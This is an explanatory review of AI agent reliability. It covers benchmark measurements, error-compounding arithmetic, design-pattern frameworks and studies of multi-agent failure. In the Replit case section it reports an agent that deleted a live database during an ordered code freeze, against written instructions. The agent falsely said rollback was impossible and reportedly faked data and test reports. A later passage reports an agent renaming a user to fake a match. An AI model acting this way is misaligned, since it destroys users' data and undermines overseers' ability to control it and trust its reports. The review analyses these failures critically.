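METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is rarely true of people's jobs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

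In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers. The staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 earned a grade of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own capabilities index. The average quality of such work is therefore still too low, which is a different problem from inconsistency. There seem to be no published results from Rabanser and colleagues' five-run protocol for either model, so we don't know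 whether the newest generation has become more consistent.

### What a hallucination rate measures

One ingredient of reliability is whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, which ordinary benchmark scoring discourages. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed:

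$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}.$$

On this measure, a hallucination rate of 60% means that the model gave false answers to 60% of the questions it did not get right, not that 60% of its answers were false. In an invented example, one model answers 90% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 60% of the rest, or 6% of all questions. Another answers 40% correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the rest, or 6.6% of all questions. The second model has a far lower hallucination rate, yet it gives slightly more false answers overall, and about one in seven of its answers is wrong, compared with one in sixteen for the first. To decide how far to trust an answer, a user needs to know the model's accuracy as well.

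The rate matters most when an agent lacks a fact it needs, for example when a colleague asks which department organized a meeting and nobody has told the agent. A model that tends to guess on trivia may well guess in that situation too, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this. A low rate also doesn't guarantee that the model abstains on the right questions, as Moon's experiments with smaller models showed.

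## What do ad hoc designs lack, and what does a systems framework add?

Even the newest models sometimes guess when they should abstain, and small error rates add up over a long task. Dao and colleagues base their case for structured design on three premises: foundation models make errors at some rate, the design of the system around the model determines whether anything catches an error before it does harm, and ad hoc designs often contain nothing that would. If all three are true, a better design should make the same model fail less often.

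### What a check is worth

Suppose a task has 200 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the run. The chance of success is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Now add a check after every step that catches 90% of errors, and suppose the agent redoes those steps correctly. Only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to $0.999^{200}$, about 82%. More generally, if the model errs on a share $e$ of steps, the check catches a share $c$ of the errors, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of those, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

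$$S = [\,1 - e(1 - cr)\,]^n .$$

The result is sensitive to both $c$ and $r$. A check that catches only half the errors gives 37%, and one that catches 90% gives 33% if the agent repairs only half of those it catches. The second attempt doesn't have to be perfect, since a retry that is right 99% of the time and goes through the same check still gives about 82%. But it must be a fresh attempt. When an agent fails because it lacks a fact, asking again may just produce another guess.

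The example also assumes that the check never rejects good work. If it rejects 1% of correct steps, and the agent replaces each with a wrong version that passes, success falls to 11%, which is worse than having no check. The check must also come before the damage, since no later check could have recalled the misdirected password. Its catch rate also depends on the type of error. A check that catches every malformed command but no well-formed mistakes could catch 90% of errors on one set of tasks and almost none on another.

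This arithmetic doesn't favour design over a better model, since raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% has the same effect as the check. It also supports checks, which differ somewhat from structured design. A coding agent built by trial and error may run thorough tests after each change, and a carefully specified scaffold may lack the one check that matters. The third premise is therefore a claim about what builders usually do, and Dao and colleagues don't measure how often ad hoc designs lack checks.

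### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit that creates software from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

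80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces the agent's own messages, which are the most detailed account of the deletion. According to these messages, the agent saw an apparently empty database and ran a command that pushes an app's table definitions to its database. The command had seemed safe because the database tool reported "No changes detected". A project instruction file prohibited the agent from making more changes without explicit permission.

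In the messages, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked". The messages are weak evidence of what happened, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior even with no record of the cause. They also contain no explanation of why the database looked empty before the command ran. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one that serves an app's real users.

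The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, rollback covers database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". So the model lacked the relevant information and gave a definite answer anyway, like the agent that guessed which department had organized a meeting.

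| What went wrong | Missing safeguard | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a destructive command on live data | Development work and the live app shared one database | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default |
| The agent made changes during a freeze | The freeze existed only as written instructions | A planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes |
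| The agent said the data was unrecoverable | The agent had no access to the documentation on rollback | Access to the documentation, and one-click restoration |

SaaStr welcomed the second change, the planning mode, but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. On 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such platforms, and seconds later the agent broke another one. An instruction in the context makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas removing the agent's permission to write to the database makes it impossible. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports, which none of the announced changes dealt with directly. A scaffold could address the false reports by running the tests itself and showing the user the raw results.

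Replit has since added more protections for live data. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, the software flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Replit also keeps a continuous history of the production database, covering seven days by default, and can restore the data to any second in that period. The final check is now the user, who can still approve a harmful change.

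The case supports the second premise well. Separating the databases would have protected the live data even if the model had made the same mistakes, because separation limits what an error can reach without having to detect it. However, this remedy was ordinary software practice and required no new theory of agents. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that companies should apply the controls professional developers already know and never rely on AI guardrails alone. One well-publicized failure also can't show how common such gaps are.

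### Five problems and five subsystems

Dao and colleagues want to replace case-by-case repairs with a general plan. They sort the troubles of agents into five classes:

- **World modelling:** the agent's picture of its surroundings is wrong or inconsistent, for example because the model follows its training instead of a document it has retrieved.
- **Cognition and decision:** the agent reasons badly, expresses unreliable confidence or makes plans that break down over long tasks.
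- **Execution and interaction:** the agent misuses tools, copes poorly with changes in its environment or gets stuck after an error.
- **Learning and governance:** the agent forgets old knowledge as it acquires new knowledge, or acts against people's values in ways that are hard to explain.
- **Collaboration:** agents misread each other's messages and plan poorly together.

They then divide the agent into five subsystems. Suppose a coding agent queries a database and gets an empty reply. The Perception & Grounding subsystem receives the raw reply and turns it into a structured percept, such as "the customer table has no rows". It passes this to Reasoning & World Model, which updates the agent's model of the situation and selects an action. That subsystem sends an action plan to Action Execution, or a request to Inter-Agent Communication if another agent is needed. Learning & Adaptation receives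 the results as feedback and sends back changes to the agent's strategy and additions to its knowledge.

The subsystems form layers. Reasoning & World Model is the protected core. Perception, execution and the optional communication subsystem surround it and connect it to the outside world. Learning & Adaptation is the outer layer and observes the other subsystems.

In a plain agent loop, all of this happens in one growing transcript, and the empty reply goes straight to the model as text. The layered design gives developers a specific place to check whether the reply makes sense before the agent acts on it. If a table had 1,200 rows an hour ago and has none now, the agent should at least run a second query, but a developer still has to write that rule.

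### The twelve patterns

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in software design. Dao and colleagues offer twelve patterns for agents, organized into four groups.

| Group | Patterns and their purposes |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Integrator validates incoming information; Retriever gives the reasoning core simple access to relevant memories; Recorder saves the agent's state for later restoration |
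| Cognitive and decisional | Selector chooses and ranks goals; Planner breaks goals into steps; Deliberator picks the best concrete action at each step |
| Execution and interaction | Executor carries out actions and collects feedback; Tool Use provides one secure, standard interface to all tools; Coordinator manages messages between agents |
| Adaptive and learning | Reflector looks for the causes of outcomes; Skill Build turns experience into reusable procedures; Controller monitors behavior against ethical principles |

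Some of these adapt well-known patterns from a 1995 textbook by Erich Gamma and three co-authors. Tool Use, for instance, combines a Proxy, which controls access to another component, with an Adapter, which translates between incompatible interfaces. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the ideas are old and present the catalogue as a way to organize them.

In the Replit case, the catalogue would only partly point a developer to the right safeguard. Tool Use comes closest, because an interface that handles every command could block writes to live data. But the short descriptions of the patterns mention neither separate environments nor human approval, so developers would have to think of blocking those writes themselves.

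A rival catalogue, Huang and Zhou's *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), addresses this point more directly. It classifies 28 patterns by what a component does and how control flows through it. Its Approval Gate pattern blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list and sends everything else to a person. Blast Radius Control nests limits on files, network access and spending to contain the damage from any mistake that gets past the gate. Either pattern could have saved Lemkin's data if someone had classified the database command as dangerous or put the live data out of the agent's reach.

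### The ReAct case study

Dao and colleagues demonstrate their method on ReAct, the loop of written thoughts, actions and observations used by the household agent that looked for a knife. Their first step, "deconstruct", matches the parts of ReAct to the five subsystems. The written thoughts serve as Reasoning & World Model, and the agent's picture of the world exists only in the context, where it is implicit and temporary. Perception consists of pasting each observation into the context as unstructured text. The "act" step corresponds to Action Execution. ReAct has no learning and no communication between agents.

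They then diagnose ReAct's weaknesses. ReAct doesn't validate observations or manage the growing context. Its free-form thoughts lead to poor plans, it has no robust way to recover when a tool fails, and the agent doesn't retain what it learns from a failure after the run ends.

The third step, "prescribe", adds six of the twelve patterns to the loop.

| Pattern | What it receives | What it checks or does | What it returns |
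|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Each new observation | Looks for critical inconsistencies | Valid data to the reasoning core, or an alert to Recorder and Reflector |
| Retriever | Valid data from Integrator | Finds relevant stored context | That context, for the next thought |
| Recorder | The agent's current state, or a problematic one | Saves it, with no check of its own | A state the agent can go back to |
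| Executor | The action the model has chosen | Carries it out and collects the result | Feedback for Reflector |
| Tool Use | Any call to an outside tool | Passes it through a standard interface | The tool's result |
| Reflector | Feedback, or an inconsistency that Integrator found | Analyses why something failed | Changes to future strategy |

The Integrator would be useful when the context already contains both an expectation and the evidence against it. For example, the office agent clicked to open Mark's chat and then sent his password to Mike. A component that compared the expected chat with the one on the screen would have found the mismatch, and a few lines of ordinary code could do this.

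Other failures are harder to fix in this way. When the household agent tried to clean a knife at a countertop, the game returned "Nothing happens". That message was accurate, so Integrator should accept it. Reflector would then have to infer that the agent was standing in the wrong place, which the model had already failed to do. If Reflector is another call to the same model, it may well fail too. The agent that confused a board game with a district of Venice also received a true observation, and Integrator could reject it only if it could detect that the page was about the wrong San Marco. The case study doesn't specify what Integrator compares an observation with, or whether code, a model or a person makes the comparison.

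The diagnosis also doesn't match ReAct's labelled failures on HotpotQA very well, since they included many reasoning errors but no hallucinations. Cleaner observations might prevent some reasoning errors, but they wouldn't by themselves stop an agent from repeating a useless step. The learning component has its own risk, because a Reflector that draws the wrong lesson could spread the mistake to later tasks, as stored mistakes did in the experiments with agent memory.

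Dao and colleagues describe their framework as "primarily conceptual" and call for benchmarks against simpler designs. They also note that Reflector and Controller add complexity and may require more computation. Their case study shows that one can describe ReAct in the framework's vocabulary and list parts that ReAct lacks. But no one ran the improved version, so the study doesn't show that adding those parts would make ReAct more reliable. No later published work seems to have tested the twelve patterns either.

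### Is the theory doing any work?

Dao and colleagues contrast their framework with the earlier *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The catalogue draws 18 patterns from a review of 57 studies and a search for real products that use them. The patterns range from ways of clarifying a user's goal to voting among agents, and include guardrails, which inspect everything entering or leaving the model. A decision chart helps designers choose, for example, between a plan with one path and a more resource-intensive plan with alternatives at each step.

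Dao and colleagues object that this catalogue collects features people have observed without a theory of why the parts interact as they do. They say their own framework comes from the first principles of system theory. But they give no argument that an agent must have exactly five subsystems, and they acknowledge that the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting is standard in AI textbooks. Huang and Zhou divide similar territory into seven functions. Both divisions may be useful, but neither seems to follow from a theory that rules out the other.

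The CSIRO catalogue by Liu and colleagues also has the practical advantage of listing each pattern's drawbacks as well as its benefits. For example, guardrails require extra computing resources and can make the final output hard to explain. A central registry of tools can become a single point of failure, and an automatic evaluator depends on the quality of its test cases. But the evidence that the patterns work is also thin. It consists mainly of existing uses and examples from the team's own research projects, without before-and-after measurements of reliability.

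Dao and colleagues also present their patterns as a response to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper by Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) that calls for a systems perspective. Systems theory studies how complex wholes arise from the interactions of their parts. Miehling and colleagues argue that developers focus too much on individual models, and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks that appear when agents interact with people, tools and each other. They provide no catalogue of parts and say they don't expect a systems theory to solve current risks immediately.

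Dividing an agent into well-defined components helps most when the faults lie inside components or in the connections between them, whereas Miehling and colleagues are more concerned with faults that don't appear in any single component. They cite an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user and renamed another user to match. Renaming a user is a valid operation, and a later check that a user of that name exists would pass. They also warn that a long series of low-risk decisions can add up to a serious risk, and that a person's original instructions constrain an agent less and less as agents set subgoals for each other. A check on each step, like the one in the 200-step example, could miss all of these problems.

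### Adding the parts one at a time

In October 2026, Huang, Ru and colleagues published the closest thing to a test of structured design, *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*. They built three small systems, injected faults into them and switched safeguards on and off. The study follows up Huang and Zhou's framework, not the one by Dao and colleagues, but it bears on the premise both frameworks share, that design determines what happens to an error.

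One system updates business records, one passes files between two programs, and one publishes maps. Each has two sets of safeguards. The first checks information, for example by tying an action to a trusted record or inspecting the map a user would receive. The second controls execution by fixing the order of steps, recording finished work so that a restart won't repeat it, and retrying or repairing known errors. The researchers wrote 12 kinds of scenario for each system and ran ten variations of each kind, which all gave the same result.

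Each cell in the table shows how many of the 12 kinds of scenario the system completed correctly, how many it rightly refused or stopped, and how many it falsely reported as done. In the rest, the system failed without claiming success.

| Safeguards | Business records | Shared files | Map publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 0 / 8 | 2 / 0 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 8 |
| Information checks only | 4 / 2 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 1 / 3 / 1 |
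| Execution controls only | 6 / 0 / 4 | 7 / 0 / 5 | 2 / 0 / 10 |
| Both sets | 9 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 4 / 1 | 8 / 3 / 1 |

The map results show why an agent needs to both catch and repair errors. A map service can report success while the user gets an error message or a blank image. With checks alone, the system detected most bad maps but couldn't fix them, so false reports fell from eight to one and completions stayed at one. With execution controls alone, false reports rose from eight to ten because, in two scenarios, the system retried past a temporary publishing fault and then reported success for a faulty map it hadn't checked. With both checks and execution controls, completions rose to eight. The formula for the 200-step task predicts this because the benefit depends on the product $cr$, which is zero if either factor is zero.

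The two sets of safeguards did not always depend on each other. In the shared-file system, they dealt with separate faults, and the system completed no more scenarios with both sets than with the execution controls alone. Extra attempts did not replace either set, since raising the limit from three to six changed no result in the business or file systems.

Every complete system still failed when the evidence its verifier relied on was wrong. The business system updated the wrong record if the authoritative source named the wrong one, and the file system accepted altered contents if someone had also altered the list it checked them against.

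Huang and colleagues built the scenarios behind these counts around the faults that their safeguards address. Fixed code, rather than a language model, supplied the proposed actions, including wrong record numbers and steps in the wrong order. The experiment cleanly tests how a design handles a given error, but it doesn't show how often a model would make that error, so the counts are not success rates for real agents.

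The paper re-examines an older test in which six designs used GPT-4 to extract legal obligations from guidelines by Singapore's financial regulator. A structured design that guided the model with candidate passages scored 0.64 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, and a single pass scored 0.43. Part of the score rewarded matching the right section of the source, which the structured design was built to preserve. When Huang and colleagues removed that part, the structured design fell to 0.29 and the single pass stayed at 0.43. The test used one document and one run per design, so neither ranking is strong evidence, but the change shows how a benchmark could favour structured designs by rewarding their form.

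The study also does not show that a catalogue helps anyone build better agents. The safeguards are familiar techniques, and Huang and colleagues say that an experienced engineer might have built the same systems without the framework. They propose, but have not yet run, a study that would give engineers the same task and either a conventional checklist, a plain list of patterns or the full framework, then test what they build.

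### The price of extra components

Even in runs without faults, the full set of safeguards raised the number of operations from two to five in the business system, from six to twelve in the file system and from one to three in the map system. These were lightweight local operations. If a component is a separate call to a language model, each use takes time and costs money.

Such a component can also make mistakes. If each of the six patterns added to ReAct introduced a harmful error once in 1,000 uses, and the agent used all six at every step, the chance of completing 200 steps without such an error would be only about 30%. If the patterns also raised the agent's own chance of success from 13% to 82%, its overall chance would be about 25%, which is still an improvement but loses most of the gain. Ordinary code that compares two values should fail much less often than a model that judges whether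 an observation is plausible, so the reliability of an "Integrator" depends heavily on which of the two it uses.

Human oversight has drawbacks too. Huang and Zhou note that users who face too many approval requests start approving by reflex, which makes the approval step useless when it matters. Tighter limits on what an agent can reach also reduce what it can do. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the simplest defensible design, running it to find where it first fails, and adding the simplest control that addresses that failure. They also recommend that designers record which patterns they rejected and why.

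## Do several agents correct each other's errors or spread them?

Huang and colleagues advise starting with the simplest defensible design, and this advice matters most when considering whether to add another agent. A second agent can catch the first one's mistakes, but it can also make its own or pass the first one's on. A multi-agent system is two or more agents, usually with separate contexts, working on the same task. Dao and colleagues' framework allows for such systems, but they don't measure whether these make fewer errors than single agents.

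### Four ways to arrange a team

Suppose a user asks whether a company could repay its debts from one year's profits. Agent A reads the accounts, agent B reads the news and agent C researches the company's operations. A misreads a debt of $4 billion as $400 million, but B finds an article with the right figure.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where the error could be caught | How the error could survive |
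|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agents never communicate, and a final step combines their reports | Only in the final step, if it compares the reports | Both figures end up in the answer |
| Central orchestrator | One agent assigns the work and reads the results | The orchestrator notices the conflict and sends A back to the accounts | The orchestrator accepts A's figure and passes it to the others as fact |
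| Peer exchange, or debate | The agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds | B challenges A's figure | B gives up the correct figure to agree with A |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other | The orchestrator or B notices | The extra messages leave different agents working from different figures |

In every arrangement, B's discovery helps only if something compares the two figures and picks the right one. If all three agents run the same model, they may all misread the same line in the same way, and then there is no conflict to notice.

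### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. One of these, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents that play executives, programmers and reviewers. Depending on the framework, the teams failed on 41% to 87% of benchmark tasks. (Later papers sometimes quote these figures as failure rates in production, which they are not.)

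Cemri and colleagues derived 14 failure modes by closely reading 150 runs. Human annotators revised the definitions until they could apply them consistently, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then labelled the full collection of runs.

The modes fall into three groups. System-design failures, such as ignoring the task's specification, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, made up 44% of the labels. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input. The remaining 24% were verification failures, where the team stopped too early, checked too little or checked wrongly.

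A team of agents can have the right information and still not use it. In one of the misalignment failures, a supervising agent told another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent found out that the username had to be a phone number but didn't report this, and the login failed.

### Was the design at fault?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organize the team of agents, and they conjecture that better models alone won't remove them. That would support Dao and colleagues. But labeling what went wrong in a run isn't enough to show what would have prevented it. The taxonomy lists step repetition under system design, for example, though the cause could be the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, which a change in the model's training removed. A reviewer agent that approves a broken program might lack clear instructions, or its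 model might be unable to detect the fault.

A better test is to keep the model fixed and change the design, and Cemri and colleagues ran two small tests of this kind. ChatDev completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) in its original form, 11 (34.4%) with clearer role instructions, and 13 (40.6%) with a new structure in which work went back for revision until a lead agent confirmed that it had passed review. All three versions failed most of the tasks, and with so few tasks, luck could explain much of the difference between versions.

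The other test used AG2, a framework in which agents converse to solve a problem, on school mathematics. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%, while a new structure with a separate verifying agent reached only 85.5%. With GPT-4o, the same new structure raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8%. Design can affect results when the model stays the same, but here how much the new structure helped also depended on the model. If improving either the design or the model removes a failure, it may be wrong to attribute that failure to only one of them.

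Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps show which labels matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to another agent system. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, while step repetition appeared in 71% and 59%. Repetition may often be a normal part of exploring. The larger gap for incorrect verification is partly due to how the label is defined, because approving an answer is a mistake only if the answer is wrong.

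The labels also depend on who assigns them and on the kind of team. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models acting as judges can disagree about why the same run failed, and that different underlying models fail in different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps a private context. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure modes, including step repetition, don't occur in these teams, but new ones do, such as an agent having a useful capability that the others never discover. So the taxonomy is a good guide to where a team might fail, but almost all the evidence that design is a cause of failure comes from the two small experiments.

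### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger controlled comparison. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations. These combine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five designs (a single agent and the four arrangements above). Every design had the same tools and task prompts. Teams normally had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement needed one.

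The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8%, central | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | +9.2%, peer | −35%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, peer | −11%, independent |
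| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, central |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Using a team instead of one agent raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% in the best case and lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0% in the worst. On average across all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

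PlanCraft shows how dividing a simple task among agents can create unnecessary work. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A central team split this task into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages, even though the task takes only three steps.

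The poor results for independent agents are weak evidence about designs that compare independent answers, such as systems that vote on each step. Kim and colleagues' final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, which isolates the effect of working in parallel.

It's also doubtful that all the designs used equal amounts of computation. According to the paper, they had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But the listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, a peer team up to 27 and the workers in a central team up to 45. The paper also reports that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as central or peer teams, although all three had almost equal success rates. That is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. If teams got more computation, their losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and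 some of their gain on Finance Agent may be due to the extra computation.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent, because a single agent already fails on about half the tasks.

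The paper defines two different factors. The task-level factor compares final failure rates. If $P$ is the share of tasks completed, then

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}.$$

The 17.2 and the 4.4 come from the trace-level factor. Kim and colleagues define it as a measure of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the run records. They give no formula for it. The next table compares it with the task-level factor, calculated from the paper's average success rates.

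| Design | Extra turns | Average success | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Peer | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents therefore failed 18% more often than one agent, and the other teams failed about as often as one agent did. (Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than their averages imply.)

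The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest score on this measure of work caused by coordination failures, yet they exchange no messages and the paper records no coordination failures for them. Their score of 17.2 can't measure total work either, because they took only 58% more turns than a single agent. In the paper's statistical model, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success. These numbers are a poor basis for estimating how much safer an orchestrator makes a system.

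In the same paper, single agents omitted a fact they had established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Outright contradictions also became rarer. But new errors appeared when agents misread messages or lost track of who was doing what. These affected 1.8% of cases in central teams, 3.2% in peer teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most messages to manage. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but they didn't complete noticeably more tasks.

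### Do extra agents stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for the others to fix, while coordinating them still adds overhead.

The figure comes from an equation fitted to all 260 configurations. With the other terms held fixed, the estimated benefit of more agents is proportional to

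$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

where $z$ is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at $z \approx 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The first coefficient, 0.040, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the exact threshold is very uncertain.

The paper describes this ceiling as its most robust finding, but the statistics it cites are for a different coefficient. It also includes a test that accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. In that test, the single agent's success rate is a statistically significant predictor in its own right ($p = 0.004$), which means only that teams do better where single agents do better. The coefficient that expresses the ceiling, −0.236, is not significant ($p = 0.105$).

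The paper also offers some more direct evidence for a ceiling. It lists results for 16 pairings of a model with one of the two coding benchmarks. The single agent scored at least 45% in seven of them, and in six of those seven it beat all four teams. In the other nine, the best team always beat the single agent. Each score rests on only 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy scores will usually beat one noisy score by luck, so the teams' nine wins are weak evidence. The single agent's six wins are stronger evidence because the teams had that advantage.

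But the 45% rule has exceptions, so a single agent's success rate isn't enough to predict whether a team will do better. Peer teams did slightly better on WorkBench, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and central teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time.

The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it. An equation that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Measures of how the agents coordinate, the paper's main theoretical contribution, therefore add very little predictive power.

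Kim and colleagues report that their framework picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. When they tested three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, the framework's equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a central or peer team was best each time.

### How a debate loses the right answer

In peer exchange, agents are supposed to change their answers in response to a better argument, but they may also change them just because they are outnumbered. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, coding and general knowledge.

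Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of failed debates and 35% of a sample of 500 successful ones. Premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer before checking it, appeared in 71% of failed debates but 20% of successful ones. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the ability to recover from errors separates good debates from bad ones. This is partly circular, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they suggest that successful teams weren't simply the ones that reasoned well from the start.

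On six of the question sets, Pitre and colleagues also tracked what happened to the first-round majority. A correct minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. Correct minorities did worst on ethics questions, where they failed in 28.8% of debates and succeeded in 1.9%.

In the same data, though, 20.7% of debates went from a wrong majority to a right answer, and only 3.6% went from a right majority to a wrong answer. Corrections outnumbered corruptions on all of the six question sets but ethics. Most corrections seem to have come from agents finding a new answer, sometimes with new evidence, rather than from a correct minority persuading the others. That may be why ethics did so badly, since it offers few facts to look up. The data don't show whether the same models would have improved as much if each had reconsidered its answer alone.

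Changes to the team's structure had little effect. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but agents suppressed correct minorities more often. Adding a hierarchy stopped some teams from switching back and forth between answers but did not lower the overall failure rate, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Giving the agents a way to retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. These teams mostly lacked information, which weakens the case for better organization as the main remedy, at least in debates among fairly small models.

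Mixing different models might break up a false consensus, since the models may have different blind spots. Pitre and colleagues found that mixed teams had fewer recovery failures than single-model teams but more communication failures. Among the 13 mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, peer teams scored an average of 2 percentage points higher than teams made up only of the stronger model, while centralized teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower.

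### Coordination as a separate layer

Comparisons between teams of agents are hard to interpret if one team also has access to more information than another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes specifying coordination separately from the agents and the information they can access. The specification lists the agents, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their answers, when it stops and what it does when an agent fails. This applies the structured design that Dao and colleagues recommend to the connections between agents. It also lets researchers change the coordination without changing anything else.

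Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the probability of events on 100 prediction markets. The markets closed after the model's training data ended, and web search was off. They scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: research, then analysis, then forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
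| Three independent agents, answers combined | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
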